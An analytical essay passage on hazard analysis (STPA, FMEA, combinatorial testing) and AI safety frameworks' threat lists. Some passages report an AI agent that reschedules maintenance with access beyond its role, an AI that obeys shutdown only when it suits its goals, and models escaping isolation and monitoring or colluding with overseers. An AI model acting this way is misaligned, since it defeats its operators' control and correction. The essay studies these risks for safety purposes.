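Suppose a shop runs its website from two data centres, North and South, each able to serve 1,000 requests a second. An AI agent balances the traffic by sending commands to a router. It receives traffic data from each centre continuously, but receives a report of each centre's capacity only every ten minutes. A maintenance team may take servers out of use whenever the remaining servers can carry the current traffic.

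#### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything the people involved are not willing to lose. Here the loss is that customers can't place orders. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazard is that a data centre receives more requests than it can serve. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "server failure" at this stage, because that narrows the search too early, and they suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards.

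The analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as that neither centre may receive more traffic than it can serve. They also write a constraint for when prevention fails, which requires the company to detect an overloaded centre and reduce its load.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give orders and what feedback comes back. The agent commands the router, which sends requests to the two centres. The centres return traffic figures and capacity reports. Engineers supervise the agent and the maintenance team. The team is also a controller, because it decides how many servers are running. The diagram shows that the agent and the maintenance team can both change how much spare capacity South has, and that no information passes between them.

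#### Unsafe control actions and their causes

The analysts then consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table lists these for the agent's command to move traffic from North to South. The right-hand column shows the last step, in which the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action could occur.

| Type | Unsafe control action | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves traffic at North when North can't serve it | The latest report is older than a loss of servers at North |
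| Wrongly given | The agent moves traffic to South when South can't serve it | The latest report is older than the maintenance at South |
| Wrong time or order | The agent moves traffic before South's servers have finished restarting | The report counts servers as soon as someone switches them on |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps moving traffic after South is full | The agent waits for the next report before it stops |

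The analysts also ask how a correct command might have no effect. For example, the router might apply it only to new customers, while those already connected stay at North.

The case in the "wrongly given" row could happen as follows. At 2:00 p.m. North receives 700 requests a second and South receives 500, and the report correctly lists each centre's capacity as 1,000. At 2:01 the maintenance team takes 40 percent of South's servers out of use. The remaining servers can handle 600 requests a second, which is enough for South's traffic. At 2:04 a sale raises North's traffic to 900, and both centres can still handle their own load.

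The agent, however, now has 1,400 requests to balance between two centres that look equal, so it moves 200 to South, and each centre receives 700. By the agent's figures, South is at 70 percent of capacity, but the true figure is 117 percent. Customers who get no answer try again and add to the load. The next report is due at 2:10. If the agent had done nothing, no customer would have noticed the maintenance or the sale.

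#### The interaction that a part-by-part analysis misses

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, analysts take each part in turn, ask how it could fail and trace the effects. For this system they would probably consider a crashed server, a dead router, a missing capacity report and an agent that stops responding. None of these happens in the example. The report comes out on time and is accurate when it does. The maintenance team follows its rule, the agent balances the load correctly given its figures, and the router works as instructed. The overload happens because two reasonable decisions rely on the same spare capacity.

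FMEA does not lead a team to list "report out of date" as a failure, because a report that is four minutes old meets its specification, though a careful team might list it anyway. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts look for deviations from intended conditions, might be more likely to find it.

Forbidding the agent to act on an old report would be risky. As the "not given" row shows, North might be the centre in trouble, and the agent would then do nothing while North failed. It would be better to have the maintenance team's software announce a reduction in capacity before it removes any servers, and to have the agent move traffic in small steps while watching for errors. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 also began with an automatic move of traffic to a gateway short of servers, though a software defect caused most of the damage.

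### How much more does it find?

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and other older methods. They say that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios the older method found and many more, often involving software or no failure, and that it took much less time and money. In some cases, they report, there had already been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause.

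The accidents kept secret from the analysts are the most persuasive evidence, because hindsight can't have helped. But the claim comes from the method's developers, who don't say how many comparisons there were, how many hazards each method found or who did the analyses. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. A fair comparison would give the same system to separate teams with equal skill, time and information. A perfect record is also a little surprising, because these methods depend so much on judgement that a team using an older one should occasionally notice something the STPA team missed.

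Counting hazards can also mislead. Suppose STPA produces 200 scenarios and FMEA produces 80. The longer list is better only if enough of the extra scenarios could happen and the engineers have time to deal with them.

STPA's developers include the Mars Polar Lander among accidents whose causes, they say, methods based on taking a system apart "cannot identify". The case is awkward evidence for that claim, because JPL's experts had identified the critical event with a fault tree, which is one of those methods. STPA might have helped earlier, by making the designers ask when a command to stop the engines would be unsafe. But the experts went wrong because they believed an incorrect description of the software, and an STPA team given the same description could have made the same mistake.

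### Use on AI systems

Leveson's model suits AI in one respect, because an AI component can cause harm without anything in it breaking. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that the system was not designed to recognize a truck crossing its path. Tesla relied on the driver to step in, but they also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better road tests of the vision system alone would not have revealed this second problem.

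Dobbe says a controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act, the ability to observe, and a model of the process. He uses them to explain how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of software that rated people's risk. The software used illegitimate information, and nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that anyone who had done so could have written a constraint against unjustified accusations. That is true, but officials would also have had to want such a constraint, and a hazard analysis cannot make them want one.

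Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to a larger worry, that people might lose the ability to direct or stop advanced AI. They list ways an AI could undermine each part of a simple control loop, in a table that analysts can use as prompts. In one entry, an AI system has different goals from those its operators assumed, and it obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its goals. Other entries concern operators who can't process information as fast as the AI, and organizations that depend on it too much to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues think actions with unsafe timing or duration may be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems and people work at such different speeds.

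STPA deals with a difficulty that Perrow's theory had with the Hugging Face break-in, where the parts had aims of their own. It already treats people as parts of a system, and people sometimes deceive their supervisors. Barrett and colleagues compare controlling an advanced AI to a chief executive's control of an organization with far more collective ability than any one person. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, since an AI might deceive people faster and on a larger scale.

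Barrett and colleagues have so far analysed only one kind of loop, in which a person controls a process that contains an AI. They leave out AI systems that act as controllers, interactions among several agents, and AI that changes its own training. Their table therefore does not cover the traffic agent in the worked example or the 1,200 agents at OpenAI. They did not compare their approach with any other, and they point out that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

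They also cite two other applications of STPA to AI, both from 2025. In one, Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is encouraging, but unstructured methods are easier to outperform than FMEA or HAZOP.

### What the diagram leaves out

Like the attempts to measure complexity, STPA can find only interactions among things the analyst has included in the diagram. A case in Leveson and Thomas's handbook illustrates this limit, although they included it because no component had failed. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, its motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off at the port. The whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferry operator had no reason to put a rental company's anti-theft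 device in its diagram, and the rental company may never have thought about ferries.

The last step also relies heavily on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A reviewer can check that someone has considered all four scenario types for every arrow in the diagram, but has no similar way to check whether an arrow is missing.

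STPA provides little information about how likely a scenario is. Its developers regard this as an advantage, because software and people don't fail at random in the way a probability calculation requires. They mention an airliner battery whose maker expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. If 50 such aircraft each flew ten hours a day, they would complete 7,000 flight hours in that time. At the maker's rate, the chance of two or more such events would be about one in four million, so it is far more likely that the estimate was wrong.

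But a company with 200 scenarios and the money to fix 20 still has to choose which to fix. STPA lets it rank them by how serious the loss would be, which helps when one scenario could kill someone and another would delay a delivery. This ranking helps less when every scenario ends in the same outage, as in the data centre example. Engineers then have to estimate likelihood some other way, even if only roughly.

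AI agents make the diagram unreliable. In the worked example, the agent's only control action is to command the router. Suppose the company also gives it access to email and the maintenance calendar so that it can explain its decisions to staff. On a busy afternoon, the agent postpones the maintenance to free up capacity at South. It now controls the team's schedule, although no arrow in the diagram connects the two. The postponed maintenance may include an urgent repair.

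An analyst could draw everything the agent can reach instead of everything it is supposed to do. Twelve tools allow 132 sequences of two different tools and 1,320 sequences of three, without counting the different things the agent could do with each tool. Sending South more traffic than it can serve is a hazard whichever route the agent takes, but nobody can fill in the column of reasons for so many routes. The company could make the diagram accurate again by removing the agent's access to the calendar, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made the agent more useful than an ordinary program.

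## Whether lists of threats must miss interaction failures

An AI agent that finds paths missing from a system diagram is a problem for other safety methods as well as STPA. Most safety work starts from an enumerated threat model, or list of named dangers. If system accidents come from combinations that nobody has thought of, it seems that no list can contain them. Companies and governments have written several such lists for AI in recent years, so one can check this claim against real examples.

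### What current lists contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names abilities that call for stronger protection once an AI system has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into tracked categories, which the company tests for and prepares safeguards against, and research categories, which it is still trying to understand. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

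The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps companies comply with its AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk*, a set of guidelines for the owners of power stations, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

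| List | Named dangers | Closest entry to an interaction failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new and far deadlier ones; sabotage by AI systems that people rely on; automated research in key fields | Sabotage that nobody set up deliberately |
| OpenAI, tracked | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Hacking ability combined with the ability to act alone for a long time |
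| OpenAI, research | Long-range autonomy; deliberate underperformance in tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons | An AI that colludes with the models overseeing it |
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Cascading effects, as a feature that makes a risk worse |
| Homeland Security | Attacks using AI; attacks on AI systems; failures in AI design and implementation | Failures in design and implementation |

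OpenAI's entry on hacking is the most specific. In it, OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities might get past the isolation and monitoring meant to contain it, and that the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI published this 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The list had described the danger in outline, so the protection must have failed later, between writing the entry and building barriers that worked. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now revising the framework and that its new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

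The EU Code goes furthest in asking companies to look beyond the list. Signatories must assess the four named risks and also identify other possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, using what they know about earlier incidents. The Code's appendices mention AI models that collude or fail to coordinate as possible sources of risk, but don't describe how either could lead to an accident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter sets out how developers should secure their models against "a range of foreseeable harms".

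The Homeland Security guidelines come closest to covering the kind of accident that interested Perrow. Their entry on failures in design and implementation includes AI that has too much autonomy, is brittle, or can't be understood by its operators. Waymo's blocked junctions and the deletion by Amazon's coding agent would both fit there. But the entry is so broad that almost any accident involving AI would fit, and it includes no specific combination of failures that an engineer could test.

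None of these lists describes several ordinary faults combining in a power grid or a data centre. One reason is the size of the harm they address. OpenAI's framework covers only harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The Microsoft outage cost an estimated $7 billion and would have had to cost nearly thirty times as much to meet the financial threshold.

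OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category narrow the list further. It must be possible to identify a causal pathway to the harm, which excludes an accident that nobody can yet describe. This requirement is sensible, since OpenAI can't measure a model's progress towards a danger without some idea of how the danger would arise. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, which excludes a cascade of overloaded servers because such cascades are older than modern AI. Anthropic writes that its own policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and leaves other harms to other rules.

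Lists can also miss interactions because responsibility is divided. A company that trains a model lists the model's dangers, and an electricity company lists those of its grid, so an interaction between the two may appear on neither list, as with the rental cars that could not leave the ferry. The *Safety and Security Chapter* covers general-purpose models and not the AI systems built from them, although signatories should consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A developer may never learn that its model is running a pumping station.

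### Unlisted, unforeseen and unforeseeable

A danger is *unlisted* if it is absent from the list, even if everyone responsible knows about it. AI persuasion, for example, is unlisted in OpenAI's framework because the company decided, when it revised the framework in 2025, to deal with that risk elsewhere. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would rely instead on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

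A danger is *unforeseen* if nobody responsible anticipated it, whether or not they could have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unforeseen gap. The filters were not running on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider those platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". A complete inventory of the places where people use the models would probably have revealed the gap.

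A danger is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have anticipated it with the knowledge and effort available. In the 1930s, manufacturers began filling refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons because these gases neither burn nor poison people. Chemists realized only in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. A 1935 safety review of a refrigerator would not have found this danger, however careful it was.

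The remedy depends on whether a danger is unlisted, unforeseen or unforeseeable. Someone can quickly add an unlisted danger to the list. More analysis or a wider range of reviewers may reveal an unforeseen one. More analysis won't reveal an unforeseeable danger until knowledge improves, so until then the only protection is safeguards that don't depend on knowing the cause.

People often disagree about whether an interaction was foreseeable. One that takes a month of analysis to find is foreseeable for a national power grid operator but perhaps not for a bakery. After an accident, its path looks more obvious than it was, so investigators tend to classify too few interactions as unforeseeable. The company involved has an incentive to classify too many that way.

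*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, draws a related distinction between questions that people know they can't answer and questions they haven't thought to ask. How a model will behave in a hospital is a known unknown, while a new ability that nobody imagined is an unknown unknown. A list can include known unknowns as open questions, so it can contain more than the people who wrote it understand.

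### An argument that proves too little

The argument that lists must miss system accidents has three premises:

1. A list protects against the pathways it names.
2. System accidents arise from combinations of failures that nobody anticipated.
3. The possible combinations far outnumber the entries on any list that people could write.

The third premise relies on the large number of ways parts can combine. A system with 30 parts has 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. An analyst who spent an hour on each group of five and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 71 years. Most infrastructure has far more than 30 parts, and each part can fail in more than one way.

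India's chief economic adviser makes a bold version of this argument about AI agents in an article for Mint, writing that "the failure space cannot be enumerated because the interaction space is effectively infinite". He compares networks of agents to the banks of 2008, which were each regulated but caused a crisis through the way they interacted. In his view, rules written in advance can cover only the dangers that people have already discovered, so anyone who wants to deploy agents widely should first have to show that doing so is safe.

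His conclusion about the burden of proof may be right, but it doesn't follow from the number of possible combinations. A rule can cover infinitely many cases without naming any of them, as a speed limit of 50 forbids every speed above 50. Whether a list can cover a large number of combinations depends on whether they share a feature that a rule can describe.

The second premise has a different problem. If a system accident is by definition one that nobody anticipated, then no list contains it, however long the list is, so the counting in the third premise adds nothing. The conclusion would also hold however rare such accidents were.

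The definition also rules out counterexamples to the claim that lists never catch system accidents. Suppose an engineer reads about Cloudflare's outage, adds "oversized data file" to her company's list and prevents a similar failure the next month. The list has stopped an interaction failure, but because she anticipated it, it no longer counts as a potential system accident.

A more useful claim defines interaction failures without regard to whether anyone anticipated them. In an *interaction failure*, several parts together cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. The claim is that any list people could practically make will miss a substantial share of serious interaction failures, and that adding entries won't reduce this share much. It would be false, for example, if a manageable number of tests could find most dangerous combinations, or if a few broad entries could cover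 them.

### How many factors a failure needs

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have produced the best evidence against the counting argument. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to occur together to trigger known software failures. For example, a failure that occurs whenever a pump's program reads low pressure needs one condition, while a failure that occurs only when the tank is also nearly full needs two.

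The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the number of conditions in the first column.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these collections needed more than six conditions, and most needed one or two. If this is true of software in general, testers only have to make sure that every combination of up to six conditions occurs in at least one test, rather than try every possible state of a system.

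Testing every combination of a few settings takes relatively few tests, because each test covers many combinations at once. NIST's guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a device with 34 on-off switches, which have about 17 billion possible settings. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it tries one setting of each of the 5,984 groups of three. Thirty-three well-chosen tests are enough to try every setting of every group of three, and 85 are enough for every group of four.

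The same method makes the 142,506 groups of five easier to test. Suppose each of the 30 parts either works or doesn't. Every group of five then has 32 possible states, which makes about 4.6 million cases to check. One test covers 142,506 of them, and fewer than 500 well-chosen tests can cover them all, by a standard calculation. A team could run 500 tests on a simulated system in a week if each took fifteen minutes and the computer ran day and night. So the number of combinations alone doesn't mean that people must miss the dangerous ones.

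However, the method covers only the factors that testers include, at the values they choose. The Patriot battery's tracking fault depended mainly on the time since the last restart. Tests that restarted the computer every few hours would have missed it, even if they had covered every combination of the other factors. Microsoft's load tests similarly missed the defect because they used machines with too few processor cores to show it.

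The figures also come from failures that somebody noticed, reported and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions is harder to reproduce, so engineers may have closed some of those reports without finding the cause. If each condition is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, three particular conditions coincide once in 1,000 occasions and eight coincide once in 100 million. Failures that need eight conditions would hardly appear in a few years of bug reports, but they may still matter in a system that handles billions of requests a day.

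Infrastructure raises further difficulties for these tests. They combine settings but generally don't vary the order or timing of events, both of which mattered at Three Mile Island. Testers also need to know the right result, which is easy for a program that adds up a bill but harder for an AI agent that may legitimately complete a task in many ways. An agent's instructions come as text, which doesn't divide into a fixed set of on-off conditions. Testers can vary a message's length, language or source, but they have to guess which features matter.

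### Naming a class instead of a path

Lists can also avoid the counting problem by naming a class of failures, an approach similar to Dulac and colleagues' lifeboats. In a pool of 30 identical servers, there are about 30 million ways to lose exactly ten. An engineer can cover all of them with one line, "we lose a third of the servers at peak traffic," and test it by switching off any ten.

An entry like this would have applied to the Microsoft outage even if nobody had predicted the software defect, the failover and the maintenance. Its writer would only need to know that large numbers of servers sometimes become unavailable, for whatever reason, and that the rest have to carry the load. Huang and colleagues' work on metastable failures makes such entries easier to write, because the same effect sustains retry storms with very different triggers, and the same remedy often works for them.

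The shortcut works only if the members of the class are alike in the ways that affect the result, so someone has to know what those ways are before using it. If ten of the 30 servers are new machines that handle half the traffic, losing those ten is much worse than losing ten others. Microsoft's most powerful servers were the most vulnerable, so a test that switched off servers at random might have given too optimistic a result.

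Threat lists also involve a trade-off between coverage and usefulness. The entry "something unexpected happens" covers every possible accident but is too vague to help prevent any of them. An engineer who reads "a valve sticks open and its indicator light shows it as closed" knows exactly what to fix, but that entry covers very little. "Loss of control", one of the EU Code's named risks, is closer to the first example. "We lose a third of the servers" is a better entry because an engineer can turn it into a test with a clear result.

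A danger can also appear on a list for years and still cause a disaster. Dulac and colleagues mention the insulating foam that used to break off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch. Engineers had identified the problem two decades before the *Columbia* accident, but they never fully understood it, and their attempts to stop it failed. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. NASA had listed the foam as a danger but didn't adequately understand how much damage it could do.

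Lists of threats need not miss interaction failures. A list can include them individually, after systematic testing, or as classes. Both methods are limited by how well the people using them know which factors and differences matter, and the better arguments for the limits of lists start from this limitation.

### When the theory itself is wrong

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers certify dangerous technologies, thinks some accidents will be missing from every list of threats because engineering knowledge is never complete. In *'737-Cabriolet'* (2011), he calls these epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers relied on a belief that they had good reasons to hold at the time but that turned out to be false.

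His main case is an Aloha Airlines flight between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off the Boeing 737. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made 89,680 flights, and pressurizing the cabin had stretched the fuselage slightly on each one.

Boeing's engineers had thought about metal fatigue. They expected a crack to grow slowly from one place until it reached a strip reinforcing the skin. The strip would turn the crack aside, a small flap would open, and the cabin would lose pressure safely. They had pressurized a test section of fuselage 150,000 times without finding such damage.

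On the Aloha aircraft, the glue between overlapping sheets of metal had failed in places, which put more strain on the rivets, and salty air had corroded the joint. Tiny cracks formed beside many rivets at once. None was long enough to be dangerous by itself, but they joined up suddenly, and the tear ran past the strips that should have stopped it. The laboratory test ran for 150,000 cycles on a new section with sound glue, so it did not reproduce the effects of nineteen years near the sea.

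Downer argues that every test relies on a judgement about which differences between the test and the real world can safely be ignored. Engineers can test that judgement too, but the new test relies on further judgements, and at some point they have to stop. Some of the judgements they never tested will be wrong. Thousands of extra tests on the same piece of fuselage would not have helped, because the mistake was choosing that piece.

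He distinguishes these accidents from Perrow's. They don't require a complex or tightly coupled system, since even a simple structure can fail if engineers hold a false belief about it. They are more likely in new technologies, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. They can also recur, because the same false belief may be built into every aircraft of a type, whereas a system accident depends on a coincidence that may never happen again. People also learn more from accidents caused by false beliefs. After Aloha, regulators and manufacturers paid much more attention to ageing aircraft and to small cracks that link up, so this danger is now on their lists.

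The Aloha accident was also partly an interaction failure, because cracks that were harmless individually combined to cause a disaster. A diagram of the aircraft's parts would have shown the skin as a single sheet, with no sign that anything within it could interact.

But the accident doesn't show that the danger was unforeseeable. Boeing had already warned airlines about the glue, and the US aviation regulator had ordered inspections of some of the joints. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage, and criticized the regulator for not requiring inspection of all the joints. As at Three Mile Island, part of the relevant knowledge existed before the accident. Downer can reply that warnings look clearer afterwards, but his theory then faces Hopkins's objection to Perrow, that mismanagement explains the case about as well.

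Downer also can't say how common these accidents are. Airliners are hard for his theory to explain, because they have become extremely safe even though engineers still rely on untested judgements. He attributes their safety to manufacturers changing designs slowly and learning from a great many flights. His theory is therefore more worrying for AI than for aviation, because AI models change much faster than airliners and their developers have much less settled theory about how neural networks behave than Boeing had about aluminium.

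### Defences tuned to expected trouble

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle found another way a good list can leave people exposed. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) models a forest on a grid where sparks are more likely to land in some places than others. A fire burns every tree connected to the one where it starts. The designer arranges trees and gaps so that as many trees as possible survive a fire, on average.

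If trees grow at random, the forest does best when they cover a little under 59 percent of the grid. Beyond that, most of them are connected and one spark can burn nearly everything. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can put firebreaks around those areas, plant almost all of the grid, and still lose very little. But this forest is fragile in new ways, and Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as "robust, yet fragile". A change in where the sparks fall, or one gap in a firebreak, can cause a far larger fire than the designer planned for.

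A 100-hectare strip of forest, divided into four blocks by three firebreaks, is enough to show the effect. Suppose a road runs beside the first 10 hectares, 90 percent of fires start in those 10 hectares, and each fire burns the whole block it starts in. The table compares three layouts of the firebreaks, ignoring the space they take up.

| Sizes of the four blocks (hectares) | Average loss if fires start where expected | Average loss if fires start anywhere | Largest fire |
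|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 45, 45 | 9 | 41 | 45 |
| 10, 30, 30, 30 | 12 | 28 | 30 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The layout in the top row is the best for the expected fires, with an average loss of 9 hectares. It is the worst if the pattern of fires changes, for instance because people start camping in the woods. The forester reasonably put her firebreaks where, on the evidence, they would do the most good, which left fewer for everywhere else.

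If a company assigns all its testers to the dangers on its list, it has nobody left to notice others. Later accidents will then tend to be of unlisted types, partly because testing has made the listed types rarer. A reader who looks only at those accidents might wrongly conclude that the list was useless.

The middle row of the table shows the main limit of this argument. By accepting an average loss of 12 hectares instead of 9, the forester reduces the largest fire from 45 hectares to 30, and she does much better if the pattern changes. *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) similarly showed that, in Carlson and Doyle's model, a designer who tries to avoid very large losses as well as a high average loss can nearly eliminate the very large ones with only a small increase in the average. Fragility therefore comes from optimizing too closely for the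 expected pattern, and people can choose not to do that.

The model is also about a single spark in an unexpected place, so it doesn't show that a list of threats will miss interactions in particular. Nobody has shown that AI companies have weakened their protection against outages by concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks, either. Carlson and Doyle give a mechanism by which this could happen, but to find out whether it has, someone would have to compare budgets, tests and incidents over several years.

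### Estimating what a list leaves out

Anthropic has tried to argue directly that its list is long enough, in a section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The section concerns misalignment, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as hidden weaknesses in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and interference in government decisions. It then divides the total expected harm into harm through these pathways, harm through any others, and harm from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered.

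This list improves on most because it includes a term for the risk from pathways it leaves out. Anthropic judges that risk to be low. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says Anthropic's argument amounts to having tried hard to think of other pathways and finding none better than these. The post calls this unsatisfying. That criticism is reasonable, because failing to find other pathways is good evidence against them only if the search would probably have found any that existed.

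Anthropic's experience with its contractor platforms suggests some caution about such searches. The gap concerned weapons, not misalignment, so it doesn't contradict the claim about the eight pathways. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic concluded there are more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". All eight pathways also concern an AI that works against people in some way, so they would not include an accident caused by an interaction between a well-behaved model and an ordinary database.

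Incident records can be used to estimate roughly, without relying on imagination, the chance that the next incident will be of a type not seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for such estimates in 1953, developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a company has recorded 60 incidents and nine types have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 9 in 60, or 15 percent. If the company later has 240 incidents and 12 such types, the chance falls to 5 percent.

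The estimate assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which a new AI model or a new use can suddenly make false. It also counts a trivial incident the same as a disaster. Its greatest weakness is that the result depends on how someone defines a type of incident. If every exact sequence of events is its own type, all 60 incidents are unique and the next will certainly be new, but if "software failure" is a single type, the next will almost certainly be familiar. People tend to define types narrowly when they argue that lists always miss interaction failures, and broadly when they argue that nothing is really new. For someone responsible for safety, the useful types are those whose incidents have the same remedy.

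The main obstacle for AI is the lack of systematic records. Gailmard and colleagues note that there is no standard way to track what happens when people use AI, though many risks may only become apparent then. They propose a public reporting system like those for medicines and aircraft, in which reports would be compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest. Very broad requirements could swamp the system with poor data, as reports swamped the NRC before Three Mile Island.

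Such a system also needs a list of events to report, but it can list outcomes instead of pathways, which are much harder to list. For example, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that has signed the Code must report within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This applies even if nobody had imagined how the disruption could happen, as long as someone recognizes that the model was involved.

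## Protection that does not require foreseeing the failure

A rule that covers an outcome whatever its cause can require more than a report. Operators can limit how far and how fast a failure spreads, and how much people lose while it lasts, without knowing beforehand what will go wrong.

### Abandon, restrict or improve

Perrow's own policy does not require foreseeing specific failures. At the end of *Normal Accidents*, he weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of getting the same benefits by other means. He wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought they could do enormous harm and had affordable alternatives. He would have restricted marine transport, which society can hardly do without, and genetic engineering, from which he expected great benefits. He thought chemical plants, air travel and mining needed only modest improvements.

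People can use this scheme without predicting how an accident will happen, but they still have to assess the alternatives, and nuclear power shows how hard that is. When Perrow wrote, its main alternative was coal, whose smoke shortens many lives every year without causing a memorable disaster. A scheme that gives most weight to catastrophes gives those deaths little. Perrow could still be right about reactors if the worst possible accident is far worse than any so far, but his case would then depend entirely on an event that nobody has observed.

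*Accidents, Normal* also recommends less drastic measures, such as running smaller operations and moving them away from cities. Perrow sees no engineering reason to store spent fuel on top of a reactor, where a power failure could set it off. Warnings help too. When the Grand Teton dam failed in the United States, people had a few hours' notice and only a few died, whereas Italy's Vaiont dam disaster came without warning and, by his figures, killed 3,000.

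He would also make owners pay for the accidents they cause, since they take more risks when the public bears the cost. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 suggests how much of that cost can fall on people outside the company. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses, about 4 to 7 percent of the estimated $7 billion total. Unless Microsoft compensates them, its customers and the people they serve will bear most of the rest.

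### Two pools of five

Partitions and slack protect against different things. The pool of ten servers could survive the loss of only one. Suppose its owner splits it into two pools of five, gives each 425 of the 850 units of work, and stops either pool from passing work to the other. Each server still carries 85 units. If one fails, the other four in its pool must carry about 106 each, which is too much for them. Their pool goes down, but the other keeps running.

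One failure therefore stops half the service, and the whole service stops only if each pool loses a server. Suppose each server has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day, independently of the others, and nobody can repair a failed server until the next day. The table shows the daily chance of each outcome with ten servers and with twelve.

| Layout | Half the service stops | The whole service stops |
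|---|---|---|
| One pool of ten | Never | 1 in 234 |
| Two pools of five | 1 in 11 | 1 in 416 |
| One pool of twelve | Never | 1 in 215,000 |
| Two pools of six | 1 in 343 | 1 in 469,000 |

With ten servers, the partition cuts the chance of a total stop by a little under half, but half the service stops about every eleven days. The partition is worth it only if a total stop is at least 50 times as bad as a partial one. Adding two servers helps far more than the partition does, and a single pool of twelve looks like the best choice for most purposes.

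Engineers still use partitions because real failures are often not independent. A faulty data file or a retry storm can bring down every server it reaches, however many spares there are. Such a failure would stop all twelve servers in a single pool, but only six if they were split into two equal pools. Spare capacity therefore protects better against ordinary breakdowns, while partitions protect better against failures that spread, the kind that most concerns normal accident theory. A partition only helps, though, if it keeps the particular cause from spreading. Cloudflare sent its oversized file to every machine on its network, so separate pools would still have crashed together if they had all received it.

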